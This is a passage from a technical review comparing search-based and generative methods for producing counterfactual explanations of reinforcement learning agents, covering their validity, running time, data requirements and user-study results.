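| Highway driving, 2025 | 65.6% | 100% |
| Farm, 2025 | 12.9% | 35.29% |
| CitiBikes, four frequent actions, 2025 | 39% | 100% |
| CitiBikes, any change of action, 2026 | about 81% | 99% |

The Frozen Lake and highway figures for GANterfactual-RL are best read as upper limits, because the realism checks in those tasks test very little. The last row is also based on the assumption that the 99% includes only states that changed the agent's action. This is likely, because a generator that always returns a state would otherwise have scored 100%.

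In both CitiBikes tests, a realistic state had to meet the same three conditions at each station, but 39% of states were realistic in one test and 82% in the other. The higher share may be partly due to an easier question, because a generator may need to change a state more to produce one particular action than to produce any different action. The two tests also used separately trained generators, and possibly different agents, which could explain some of the difference.

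The gap between the methods is largest in GridWorld in 2025, where GANterfactual-RL gave a usable answer to about 35 of 600 questions and tree search to 508. GANterfactual-RL was close to chance in that test, so a gap this large doesn't represent generation and search in general. But search also has the larger usable share in all the other rows.

### Agents that have not finished training

Developers may want to explain an agent during training, for example to find out why it makes mistakes. After the 2023 test with partly trained agents, Gajcin ran another in 2025, again stopping training after a tenth of the usual steps. She describes her results as initial and smaller in scale. Each table cell gives the result for the fully trained agent, then for the partly trained one.

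| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL, valid | 58% → 55% | 18.17% → 22.30% |
| GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL, realistic | 76% → 47% | 32.17% → 54.48% |
| GridWorld, tree search, coverage | 75.4% → 77.6% | 84.67% → 86.50% |
| Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL, valid | 46% → 20% | 69.20% → 20.00% |
| Frozen Lake, tree search, coverage | 80.75% → 43.5% | 80.20% → 88.40% |

In both studies, GANterfactual-RL does much worse on a half-trained agent in Frozen Lake, with a validity of 20%, which is what chance would give with five actions. Its validity in GridWorld hardly changes in either study. Gajcin and Dusparic expected half-trained agents to be harder for a generator, and this was true in Frozen Lake but not in GridWorld.

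The 2023 and 2025 results disagree about how realistic GANterfactual-RL's GridWorld states are. The share of realistic states fell by 29 points in the 2023 results and rose by 22 in the 2025 results, and both changes are too large for the choice of questions to explain. The different rule checks and Gajcin's decision to measure realism only on valid states may both contribute. A fully trained agent may take an unusual target action mainly on impossible boards, while a half-trained agent may also take it on ordinary boards. If so, counting only valid states would remove fewer realistic states for the half-trained agent.

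But the simplest explanation is random variation in training. Each figure seems to come from a single trained generator, and two generators trained on the same agent from different random starting points might differ just as much. Without a measurement of that variation, neither change is good evidence about half-trained agents.

The results for tree search in Frozen Lake disagree just as sharply, with coverage falling to 43.5% in the 2023 results and rising to 88.4% in the 2025 results. This is probably because agents can be half-trained in different ways. If an agent has learned to rely on two or three actions and never takes the others, many questions have no answer. If it takes every action, but often in the wrong place, there are more counterfactual states for a search to find than there would be with a well-trained agent. The 2025 agent must have taken every action fairly often, because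 Gajcin collected 100 states for each. The 2023 agent may have neglected some of them.

The other search results from 2025 fit this explanation. All three search methods had higher coverage for the half-trained agent in both games. Rewind gained the most, with 11 points in GridWorld and 12 in Frozen Lake. Someone debugging an agent could therefore treat low coverage as a sign that the agent has stopped using some of its actions.

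Search also has the larger usable share for all four half-trained agents. The smallest gap is in Frozen Lake in 2023, with 43.5% for search against 20%. In GridWorld in 2023, GANterfactual-RL's usable share could be anywhere from 2% to 47%, compared with 77.6% for tree search.

### How fair the comparison is to generators

These figures all come from RACCER's own developers and cover only one generative method. Gajcin left out CSE, the older generative method, because it has low validity and needs access to the agent's network.

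Her version of GANterfactual-RL had small networks, with two layers of 128 units in the generator and two of 256 in the discriminator. She used the same sizes in all four tasks and changed only the number of states per training step. It is hard to tell whether more training would have helped, since Frozen Lake had the fewest training examples (48,000 in total) and the highest coverage, while GridWorld had 32 times as many examples and the lowest coverage. The 2023 paper's table of settings is supposed to cover both methods but omits the settings for the generator's networks.

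To help find the cause of the invalid outputs, a researcher could test how often the discriminator, which stands in for the agent during training, correctly predicts the agent's action in new states. If it is usually right, the problem is in the generator. If it is often wrong, the generator learned from a poor imitation of the agent, and a larger discriminator or more data might help.

Tree search also makes far more attempts per question. In GridWorld, it tries about 1,800 states, checks each with the agent and returns the best valid one, while GANterfactual-RL produces only one state. If GANterfactual-RL could make ten independent attempts, each with an 18% chance of being valid, it would find at least one valid state for 87% of questions, slightly more than tree search achieved. The usable share would rise from 6% to about 45%.

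Real attempts would not be independent, because the network always gives the same output for the same request. To get different outputs, a program would have to vary the original state slightly or use several trained generators, and these attempts might all fail on the same questions. Even so, the calculation suggests that much of the gap in coverage comes from allowing the generator only one try. The gap in realism would be harder to close with more tries.

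Huber and colleagues reached a validity of between 46% and 70% on Atari images, which the method was made for. Gajcin's small networks reached 69% in Frozen Lake and 66% in highway driving, so her adaptation does not seem to have weakened the method in those two tasks. The adaptation is a more likely cause of the poor results in GridWorld and the farm task, where coverage was far below anything Huber's team reported.

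## Running time and the access each method needs

Tree search makes many more attempts per question than GANterfactual-RL but takes much longer. In GridWorld, one search took 44 seconds, enough time for GANterfactual-RL to produce almost 15,000 states. However, GANterfactual-RL needs hours of training before it can answer any questions. Which method takes less time overall depends on the speed of the simulator, the number of questions and how often the agent changes. Each method also needs a different kind of access, so a user may be able to use only one of them.

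### What each method has to be given

| Method | Simulator | Agent | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | must return to any state the search has reached | chosen action, plus Q-values or probabilities | none |
| RACCER-Advance | must return to the original state | same as tree search | none |
| RACCER-Rewind | must return to a state several steps earlier | same as tree search | the agent's last few actions |
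| GANterfactual-RL | only for recording data | chosen action | tens or hundreds of thousands of states with the agent's actions |
| CSE | only for recording data | the network itself | many states with the agent's action probabilities |

Gajcin and Dusparic write that RACCER needs only "oracle access" to the agent, meaning it can query the agent without seeing the network's parameters. But the fidelity term uses Q-values or probabilities, so the agent has to return more than its chosen action. If the agent returns only its action, a user could set the fidelity term's weight to zero or count the steps on which a path follows the agent's choice.

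The simulator is usually the bigger obstacle. Training an agent only requires a simulator that can start new games, but a search has to return to the middle of a particular game. Gajcin and colleagues named the reset function they added to CitiBikes `set_nonstoch_state`, which suggests that it restores everything except the chance events. Those events have to vary when a search estimates stochastic certainty.

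They also changed the simulator so that a single function builds the 38 features the agent receives after every step and every reset. If a reset produced the features differently, for example with unscaled bike counts, the agent would respond to an input unlike any it had seen in training. The search might then report a change of action caused only by the formatting.

Search needs a simulator even if the agent already runs a real system, because no one can reset a real city's bikes to where they were an hour ago. GANterfactual-RL can learn from the real system's records, but it needs a lot of them. An agent that makes one decision an hour would take 57 years to record the 500,000 states that Gajcin and colleagues used. Such records would also lack the random moves that Huber and colleagues added to get more varied states. Most users would therefore need a simulator to collect the data, although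 one that can only start new games would be enough.

Olson and colleagues intend CSE for acceptance testing, in which users check an agent before they rely on it, but CSE needs access to the network itself. If a company sells an agent but keeps the network secret, its customers can't use CSE. They could still use GANterfactual-RL or RACCER if the company lets them query the agent.

### How long one answer takes

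The table gives the average time per question in seconds. The second column shows how long the simulator takes to run ten actions, which Gajcin measured for the four tasks in the main part of her thesis.

| Task | Ten actions | Tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 2025 | 0.00013 | 26.88 | 3.19 | 3.31 | 0.0003 |
| GridWorld, 2025 | 0.0008 | 44.32 | 6.29 | 6.84 | 0.003 |
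| Farm, 2025 | 0.017 | up to about an hour | 98.81 | 83.56 | 0.0003 |
| Highway, 2025 | 0.595 | up to about an hour | 496.70 | 452.10 | 0.0004 |
| CitiBikes, 2025 | not given | not run | 129.9 | 125.8 | 0.006 |
| CitiBikes, 2026 | not given | 191.2 | 34.82 | 70.66 | 0.00073 |

GANterfactual-RL is fast because it passes the state through its network once and never runs the simulator.

Gajcin found that search time depends mainly on simulator speed. A rough calculation supports this for the slower tasks. With her settings, an evolutionary search tries up to 624 sequences and runs each ten times for up to five actions, which makes up to 31,200 actions. At the speeds in the table, running them all would take 0.4 seconds in Frozen Lake, 52 seconds in the farm task and about half an hour in highway driving.

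RACCER-Advance actually took 3.2 seconds in Frozen Lake, so most of that time went to something other than simulation, probably querying the agent. In the farm task, simulation accounts for about half of the 99 seconds. In highway driving, the search took just over eight minutes, much less than calculated, probably because many simulated drives ended before five actions, perhaps when the car crashed. A faster simulator would therefore shorten the search a lot in highway driving but hardly at all in Frozen Lake.

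Tree search took seven to eight times as long as RACCER-Advance in the two small games. Gajcin did not evaluate tree search in the farm and highway tasks because one answer could take an hour. At an hour each, the 500 highway questions would have taken three weeks on one machine. The questions are independent, though, so 20 machines could have finished in about a day.

An hour is a plausible running time for the tree search on highway driving, since eight times RACCER-Advance's time on that task is 66 minutes. The same calculation gives only 13 minutes for the farm task, so either the estimate for that task is too high or something other than simulation slows the tree search down.

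Gajcin also considered tree search infeasible for CitiBikes, but in the 2026 test it took just over three minutes per question. The 2026 test asked an easier question, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the published algorithm runs all its iterations whatever the target. RACCER-Advance also became faster between the two tests, although the 2026 version used a larger population than Gajcin's other experiments. The most likely reason is faster code or hardware, so times from the two works aren't directly comparable.

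### When training pays off

GANterfactual-RL pays off once the time it saves on each question adds up to its training time. The break-even number of questions is

N = T / (t_search − t_gen),

where T is the pre-training time and the other two terms are the times per answer. For CitiBikes, the results table of Gajcin and colleagues gives T as 5×10⁴ seconds, or just under 14 hours, but their text says around 16 hours. Gajcin's earlier CitiBikes test also needed about 14 hours.

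| Search method | Break-even with 14 hours of training | Break-even with 16 hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | about 260 questions | about 300 |
| RACCER-Rewind | about 710 | about 820 |
| RACCER-Advance | about 1,440 | about 1,650 |

The 2026 test had only 100 questions, so all three searches took less total time than GANterfactual-RL. Tree search took about five hours, RACCER-Rewind about two, and RACCER-Advance just under one.

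These numbers apply only if all answers are equally good, but GANterfactual-RL gave no usable answer to about a fifth of its questions. If the user ran a search for each of those, the break-even point would rise to about 320 questions for tree search and 1,770 for RACCER-Advance.

The training time is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it seems far too long for such a small network. Collecting the 500,000 states probably doesn't explain it. RACCER-Advance tried up to 2,500 sequences in 35 seconds, so even if each sequence was one action, run once, the simulator needed only about 14 milliseconds per action. At that speed, it could have recorded all the states in about two hours. Most of the 14 hours therefore probably went into training the networks, and better code might shorten that considerably. If pre-training took one hour, GANterfactual-RL would take less total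 time than RACCER-Advance after about 100 questions.

The timing of the computation matters as well as its length, because training can run overnight, while a search makes the user wait after every question. Gajcin and colleagues argue that users need timely answers, especially when a decision looks questionable or surprising. An operator who has just watched the agent send bikes to a full station may not want to wait three minutes to find out why. The delay hardly matters to a developer reviewing yesterday's decisions, since even in highway driving, RACCER-Advance could answer almost 60 questions in eight hours overnight.

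### More actions and longer horizons

Adding actions affects the two kinds of search differently. Each iteration of tree search creates at least 250 new states in CitiBikes, compared with six in GridWorld. If each state took equally long to evaluate, 300 iterations would take about 40 times as long in CitiBikes.

An evolutionary search takes no longer when there are more actions, because the population size and the number of generations determine how many sequences it tries. But it covers a smaller share of the possible sequences, so its answers may get worse. In GridWorld, 624 sequences are 8% of all five-action sequences. In CitiBikes, even the 2,500 sequences of the 2026 test are about one in 390 million of those possible.

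Gajcin's earlier CitiBikes test supports this. Both evolutionary searches returned only one answer per question, compared with 1.7 to 9.9 in the other tasks, and the answers were distant and unreliable. Fidelity did not fall, averaging 0.20 for RACCER-Advance and 0.24 for RACCER-Rewind.

As in the farm task, Gajcin suspects that having more actions leaves fewer states that lead to each one. This is probably only part of the reason, because her targets were all actions that the agent takes often. The strict definition of an action may also matter. If the target is to send five bikes from station 2 to station 4 and the agent sends six, the state counts as invalid. A small change in demand could be enough to change the number sent, which would help explain why the answers were so unreliable.

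A looser definition might therefore help. For actions that can take any value in a range, Gajcin suggests accepting a range of outcomes instead of an exact one. In CitiBikes, a search could accept any number of bikes between the same two stations, which would reduce the 250 possible targets to 25. Users could no longer learn why the agent sent five bikes instead of six, but few are likely to ask that.

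A longer horizon also makes a search slower. Each simulation repeats the whole path from its starting state, so a ten-action path takes about twice as long to test as a five-action path, and the number of possible paths multiplies with every added action. Gajcin notes that a few steps may be enough to explain a car crash, while explaining a medical treatment may require looking back months or years. With one decision a day, three months would be a horizon of about 90 actions, and a population of 24 or 100 sequences would cover almost none of the possible paths.

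She suggests two ways to make the searches faster. Tree search could prune states with poor scores, and the evolutionary searches could start from answers to earlier questions about similar states. Pruning risks removing the unusual branch that leads to a valid state, because the scores don't depend on the target action until the search finds one. Reusing earlier answers seems safer, especially when a developer asks about several moments in the same game. A third option is to replace a slow simulator with a learned one.

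GANterfactual-RL needs more data when there are more actions, though it takes no longer to generate a state. Giving each of the 250 CitiBikes actions as many states as in the smallest Pacman dataset of Huber and colleagues would take about two million states, four times as many as Gajcin and colleagues used.

### When the agent changes

RACCER can explain a retrained agent immediately, because it queries the current agent during every search. GANterfactual-RL has to be trained again, since it learned which states led the old agent to each action. The developer could reuse the recorded states and run the new agent on each one to get its action, which should take only minutes. But the new agent may visit states that the old one avoided, and these would be missing from the data. CSE also needs new training, because retraining changes the values inside the agent's network.

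The break-even point therefore applies to each version of the agent separately. If a developer saved ten versions of the CitiBikes agent during training and asked 100 questions about each, RACCER-Advance would need about ten hours for all 1,000 questions, while GANterfactual-RL would need almost 140 hours of pre-training. Continuing to train the old generator on the new agent's decisions might take less time than starting again, at least if the agent had changed only slightly.

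Retraining matters most for agents that keep learning while in use. If the CitiBikes agent updated once a day and each new generator took 14 hours to train, an up-to-date generator would be available for only 10 hours a day.

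## What people learn from each kind of counterfactual

Only one study has compared what people learn from tree search with what they learn from a generative model. Gajcin and Dusparic ran it in GridWorld for their 2023 work. Two studies of Atari games tested generated states but no search method. One compared generated images with real frames, and the other tested how well people understood an agent's strategy.

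### Predicting the next action

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online and split them into two groups, one for each method. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 63 people in the tree search group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group.

Participants first had to pass short quizzes on the game's rules and on counterfactual explanations. They then studied two agents, one after the other. Agent A went around walls to save points, and agent B chopped through them to save time. For each agent, participants saw ten training boards with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one for CHOP and one for SHOOT. After that, they saw ten new boards without explanations and predicted what the agent would do.

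The search group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a difference of about one correct answer per person over 20 test boards. The one-sided p-value was 0.0185, so a gap this large in favor of search would be unlikely if people learned equally well from both methods. A two-sided test would give about 0.037, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every group saw counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much either method helped. Participants knew the rules and had seen each agent act on ten boards, which may be enough to predict most moves. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* offers a rough comparison from the same game, though with different participants and training examples. Its participants saw states in which the agent still would not chop or shoot, and those who saw the baseline method's states predicted 68.62% of actions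 correctly, only two percentage points below the GANterfactual-RL group.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Gajcin and Dusparic selected the boards so that participants saw only realistic counterfactuals. The study therefore can't measure the harm done by unrealistic states, which made up 24% of GANterfactual-RL's GridWorld outputs in their other tests. People using the method without this selection might learn less than the participants did.

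The choice of boards may also have favored tree search. Every training board came with two counterfactuals, so the study presumably left out boards for which tree search found none. The study also covered only two target actions, CHOP and SHOOT, so it doesn't show how people would handle questions like "why not LEFT?"

Invalid states may also have affected the result. The 2023 paper doesn't mention removing them from the user study, and 42% of GANterfactual-RL's states in the paper's other GridWorld tests were invalid. Gajcin reports the same user study in her thesis and writes that all the methods she considered return only valid states. But the study's results are the same as in 2023, so it is unclear whether this includes the states that participants saw. If participants saw only valid states, validity can't explain the five-point gap. Otherwise, the GANterfactual-RL group may often have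 learned something false, such as that the agent would shoot from a square where it would actually move, and removing the invalid states might have closed the gap.

Tree search also changed fewer features than GANterfactual-RL. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning help people predict an agent's behavior, but the search group's advantage could come from validity or smaller changes rather than reachability. The example slides show only the boards, not the actions leading to them, so participants could not learn from the paths.

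### Spotting a flawed agent

In their study of Space Invaders, Olson and colleagues asked people to identify which of two agents had a fault, rather than to predict an agent's actions. They argued that prediction is a poor test in Atari games because agents often succeed in ways that people find unintuitive.

The flawed agent could not see its own ship. Olson and colleagues had also tried hiding other things, but most of those faults were easy to spot from how the agent played. For example, an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored about as well as the normal one and looked no different to an observer.

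The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then looked at 20 explanations, ten per agent, each with the original frame, a changed frame and a picture highlighting the differences. For each explanation, they marked which objects the agent seemed to attend to. Finally, they saw a chart of their answers and judged again which agent was faulty.

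Half of the participants saw frames generated by CSE, and the other half saw nearest-neighbor counterfactuals, which are the closest real frames with a different action. The nearest-neighbor frames are valid if the agent chose the recorded actions, but Olson and colleagues mixed random moves into the recordings and don't mention removing them.

| Participants' judgment | Correct | Wrong | Can't tell |
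|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames: before seeing them | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Generated frames: after | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Real frames: before seeing them | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Real frames: after | 14 | 9 | 7 |

With generated frames, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90%. With real frames, it fell from 63% to 47%. The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.1432), and the number of wrong answers stayed the same while more people said they couldn't tell. The real frames therefore seem to have confused people more than they misled them. (One passage in the paper says that real frames significantly helped people identify the flawed agent, but this contradicts the counts.)

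The participants also had to name the object that the flawed agent couldn't see. Nobody could do this after watching the videos, but after the explanations, 60% of those who saw generated frames could, compared with 17% of those who saw real frames. Guessing both the agent and the object would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the real frames gave almost no help.

### Why the real frames failed

In the generated frames for the flawed agent, other objects kept changing but the ship never moved. A participant who noticed this could work out that the agent ignored the ship. The real frames lacked this clue because the ship and many of the aliens could be in different places in any of them. When they were, the highlights covered much of the screen, and one participant couldn't tell which highlight belonged to which image.

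Olson and colleagues may have made this worse by measuring similarity between the agent's internal representations of the frames. Two frames with similar representations could look very different to a person. A program that compared the positions of visible objects might have found better frames. The two groups also saw explanations for different target actions, because the researchers chose the actions separately for each method to get the most useful images.

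Only 17% or 18% of CSE's states were valid when Huber and colleagues tested it on the same two agents, which makes the success of the generated frames more surprising. They suggest CSE still worked for this task because people only had to notice which object never changed. GANterfactual-RL also left the ship unchanged in their example for the flawed agent, but they did not test whether people could find the flaw with its images.

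People can therefore learn more from a less realistic but closer state than from a real but distant one, at least when the fault is that the agent ignores an object. Generation may still not beat tree search at the same task, because RACCER's states are usually closer to the original than frames from other games. But any path that moves the ship could suggest that the agent responds to the ship's position. Nobody has tested whether people would find this flaw with tree search.

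Search may work better for other faults. If a driving agent brakes too late, a developer needs to see when it would have braked, and a few real states from slightly different moments could show that. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* also reports that generated earlier states helped people identify what in the environment made an agent fail, but it did not involve tree search.

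### Working out an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues tested whether people could work out what their three Pacman agents were trying to do. They had rewarded one agent for eating blue ghosts, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. One group of participants saw only original frames with the agent's action. The other two groups also saw a counterfactual for each frame, generated by CSE for one group and GANterfactual-RL for the other, with a slider that gradually turned one image into the other.

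After seeing five frames from each agent, participants chose up to two objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy. They earned one point per agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, for a maximum of 3. Choosing Pacman did not affect the score, because every agent relies on its own position.

| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
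| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People shown GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals scored significantly higher than people shown none (p = 0.001) and people shown CSE's (p = 0.038). The CSE group also scored higher than the group without counterfactuals, although Huber and colleagues had expected CSE's many invalid states to mislead people. This is weaker evidence that CSE helps, because they had planned to test only whether CSE would lower scores.

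Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the CSE group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could apply only to the GANterfactual-RL and CSE groups, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more careful on average. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the GANterfactual-RL group would still have averaged 1.45 even if the seven excluded people had scored only 0.8 each.

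This study supports generated counterfactuals in general but doesn't show they are better than search. A generator can show that a ghost matters by removing it, while a search would have to find a state with the ghost somewhere else, and Pacman would usually have moved by then too.

### Choosing between agents

Neither method has helped people choose the right agent for a job. At the end of the GridWorld study, participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The search group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.6509), and neither result is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

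Gajcin suggests that counterfactuals explain single decisions, so people learn little from them about an agent's overall preferences. In this study, the clearest difference between the agents was that one went around walls and the other chopped through them, which was also visible without counterfactuals. Participants who missed this in the original boards may not have noticed it in the counterfactual ones either.

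Huber and colleagues found no significant differences when they asked people which Pacman agent would score more points and which would survive longer. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because participants could look again at the explanations and their own earlier descriptions of the agents. Huber and colleagues think people also needed to know more about the game. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

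Gajcin and colleagues write that earlier user studies showed that counterfactuals improve understanding and support decision-making. The results on choosing agents give reason to doubt that they support decision-making, at least for this kind of decision. Someone choosing an agent might learn more from its average score and running costs than from counterfactual states.

### What people thought of the explanations

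In the GridWorld study, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. They rated those from tree search significantly more useful (p = 0.0057), complete (p = 0.0095) and detailed (p = 0.0190). Ratings did not differ significantly for how actionable (p = 0.0729), reliable (p = 0.1446) or trustworthy (p = 0.7901) the explanations seemed. Gajcin and Dusparic give no p-value for the seventh quality, satisfaction. With seven ratings, one or two may differ by chance, and only the result for usefulness would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

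People's satisfaction ratings don't always match what they learn. In the Pacman study, the group without counterfactuals had the lowest scores but was significantly more satisfied than the CSE group (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5). The GANterfactual-RL group learned the most but was no more satisfied than the others. Huber and colleagues tested only whether GANterfactual-RL increased satisfaction compared with no counterfactuals, and the p-value of 0.996 implies that it probably reduced satisfaction.

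Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual errors. Olson and colleagues had asked a separate group to rate how realistic CSE's images looked, but neither study tested whether people would learn more from images with fewer errors. The extra effort of comparing two images may have lowered satisfaction too.

### Close states and real states

A real state may help people predict an agent's actions even if it is not close to the original. In the GridWorld study, each counterfactual from tree search was another correct example of what the agent does on a board. With ten training boards and two counterfactuals for each, the search group saw up to 30 correct examples per agent. The GANterfactual-RL group saw just as many boards, but some of the examples may have been wrong.

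People might have learned from the additional examples without comparing them to the original boards. If so, random boards on which the agent chops or shoots could work just as well, and a program could find these in recorded games without a search. Random examples would not help much with the Space Invaders agent's flaw, because people had to see which objects stayed the same.

A researcher could test whether closeness to the original board helps people predict an agent's actions by showing four groups the same original boards. The first group would also see states from tree search, the second would see valid and realistic states from GANterfactual-RL, and the third would see random real boards with the same target actions. The fourth would see no counterfactuals. If the third group predicted actions as well as the first, closeness would matter little for prediction. Repeating the experiment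 with a flawed agent would show whether closeness matters more for finding faults.

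## Methods that lie between tree search and generation

Tree search runs the environment, so every state it finds follows the rules, but it can't find states that no sequence of actions leads to. A generator can produce those states, though some of its output may break the rules. Several designs try to avoid both problems, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Saulières counted only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states, and nobody appears to have tested the designs below against RACCER and GANterfactual-RL on the same agent.

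### Filtering what a generator returns

The simplest design keeps the generator and tests each state it produces. A program checks the state against the environment's rules, then runs the agent on it to see whether the agent takes the target action. If either test fails, the user gets no answer.

Gajcin and colleagues recommend careful filtering but did not build a filter. Filtering would lower a method's coverage to its usable share, which was about 81% for GANterfactual-RL in their CitiBikes test.

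A filter catches only the faults that someone thought to test for. The CitiBikes rules, for example, would not catch a state with too many bikes across the city. A designer could add a rule about the total, but a simulator enforces such rules without anyone listing them.

For rare actions, a filter gives the user no answer instead of a wrong one, which is at least not misleading. If only one output in 20 is valid, this happens 95% of the time. A program could then pass the unanswered questions to a tree search, but no published work has done this.

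Gajcin and colleagues leave building the rules into the generator to future work. One way would be to add a penalty to its loss for each broken rule. In the farm example, the generator lowered its classification loss by 0.47 while putting the average temperature 0.01 above the maximum on the scaled range. A penalty proportional to the size of the violation would need a weight of about 47 to cancel that gain. A safer way would be to have the network output the minimum temperature and two gaps that can't be negative. Adding the first gap to the minimum gives the average, and adding the second gap to the average gives the maximum, so the three are always in the right order. Neither idea has been tested on counterfactual states.

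Researchers who study self-driving cars already combine editing with checks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that removes pedestrians from real camera frames, uses a detector to verify every edit and compares six driving policies on the same edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposes at most one edit to the front camera image. The program skips the scene if the proposal is invalid. Otherwise, it runs the driving planner on the edited image and leaves all other inputs unchanged.

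These tests measure how a chosen edit changes the plan, but finding a counterfactual state means looking for an edit that leads to a chosen action. To answer "why didn't the car brake?", a program would have to try edits until one made the car brake.

### Searching over edits to the state

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) keeps the search, but each step edits the state instead of taking one of the agent's actions. It requires the original state, a list of features with their possible values, and an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. It uses no simulator or training data. It finds states in which the agent acts differently and returns those closest to the original.

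The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ_numerical |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + Σ_categorical 1(xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ).

A numerical feature, such as a row number, adds the size of its change to the distance between two states. A categorical feature, such as the contents of a square, adds 1 for any change. Two states are neighbors if their distance is 1.

The algorithm is a breadth-first search:

1. Put the original state in a queue.
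2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the agent for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add all neighbors that the search has not yet seen to the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.

The full version runs until the queue is empty. By then it has also found the robustness region, the connected set of states around the original in which the agent keeps its action. A shorter version stops once it has checked every state at the distance where the first counterfactual appeared.

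Elashkin and Grumberg prove that the shorter version finds all the closest counterfactuals and no others, a guarantee that RACCER lacks. The search visits states in order of distance, and the agent keeps its action in every state closer than the nearest counterfactual, so none of those states can block the search from reaching it.

In the GridWorld example, suppose the rows and columns are numerical and the contents of the five middle squares are categorical. The original board then has 16 neighbors. In one, there is no wall between the agent and the dragon, and the agent would shoot. In another, a tree replaces the wall, and the agent would probably chop it. In a third, the agent is one square higher and would go RIGHT, the next step of its detour. STACHE would return all three because it accepts any change of action.

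STACHE might also return two impossible boards, because it has no rule check that would reject them. Moving the agent one square to the right puts it inside the wall, as does moving the dragon one square to the left. Either move puts the agent and the dragon next to each other, so the agent may well shoot.

Elashkin and Grumberg say explicitly that its states don't have to be reachable either. They tested it on Taxi, a game in which a taxi takes a passenger to a destination on a five-by-five grid. The features allow 500 states, but only 404 are reachable. The other 96 are presumably those in which the passenger is already at the destination and the taxi is somewhere else.

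In one test state, the taxi is on the passenger's square, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the destination. The game has four destinations, so the agent must act differently for the fourth, which is probably the square where the passenger already is. The state with that destination would then be one of the closest counterfactuals, although the game would be over before the agent could act there.

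Elashkin and Grumberg also compared agents at different stages of training. In a state where the taxi has to drive to the passenger, the half-trained agent went the wrong way and had a region of one state, while the fully trained agent went the right way and had a region of 125. They conclude that regions grow for driving and shrink for actions that need precision, such as picking up a passenger. But they take a region of three states as a sign of precision in Taxi and a region of two as a sign of fragility in MiniGrid, another navigation game. A user therefore has to know the task well to interpret a region's size, and the examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

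STACHE would need two changes to answer the questions in this comparison. It would have to keep searching past states where the agent chooses some other action until it found one where the agent chooses the target action, and it would have to reject unrealistic states before returning them. It should still search through unrealistic states, because a series of single edits may have to pass through an impossible board to reach a possible one.

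With these changes, the program could probably answer "why not LEFT?", though nobody has tested this version. If the dragon were three columns further left and two rows higher, the agent's quickest way to line up a shot would be to go LEFT. That board is five edits from the original, and RACCER could never reach it. Only 6,164 boards lie within five edits, and the program would query the agent once for each, which takes very little time with a small network. Whether the program can reach a board depends only on how many edits away it is, not on how often the agent takes an action in its games.

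The method becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If all 38 CitiBikes features were whole numbers without limits, about 3,000 states would lie within two edits, 76,000 within three and 1.5 million within four. Each edit might add only one bike, which may not be enough to change the agent's plan. Elashkin and Grumberg name scale as a limitation, along with the need for meaningful features, since changing single pixels would explain little.

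### A world model that runs backwards

Another option is to learn how the environment behaves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Madhuri Singh and colleagues started from DreamerV3, an agent that trains a network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. They trained a second network on the same recordings in reverse order to predict the previous state from the current one and the action that led to it.

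When a user names an action, the forward model predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model then uses this predicted state and the action to generate the state that should have come before, which the user sees as an image.

It is not obvious why this should produce a counterfactual. The original state also leads to the predicted state, so an exact reverse model could simply return the original. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state s, given the action a and the next state s⁺, is proportional to

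Pr(s⁺ | s, a) × π(a | s) × d(s),

where d(s) is how often s occurs in the recordings. The second factor is small for the original state, because the agent would not take the action there. The reverse model may therefore prefer a more familiar state in which the agent does take it, even if that state fits the first factor less well. The method relies on this preference for the familiar.

The preference must have been strong in the experiment. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to one fixed layout of a kitchen and its surroundings, so that it would fail when something changed. They then moved, blocked or removed an object. The reverse model had been trained only on the original layout, so it probably drew the object where it used to be.

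The 70 participants watched videos of four agents failing to make coffee from a fictional recipe. All saw four snapshots per video, and 37 also saw a generated image next to each snapshot. Every participant had to choose the object and the kind of change that had caused the failure. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
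|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The difference is significant in every row (all p < 0.006). The last row overstates the certainty because it treats four answers from the same person as independent, but the separate results are strong enough without it. People who saw the generated images were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more, found the task less demanding and took no longer to do it.

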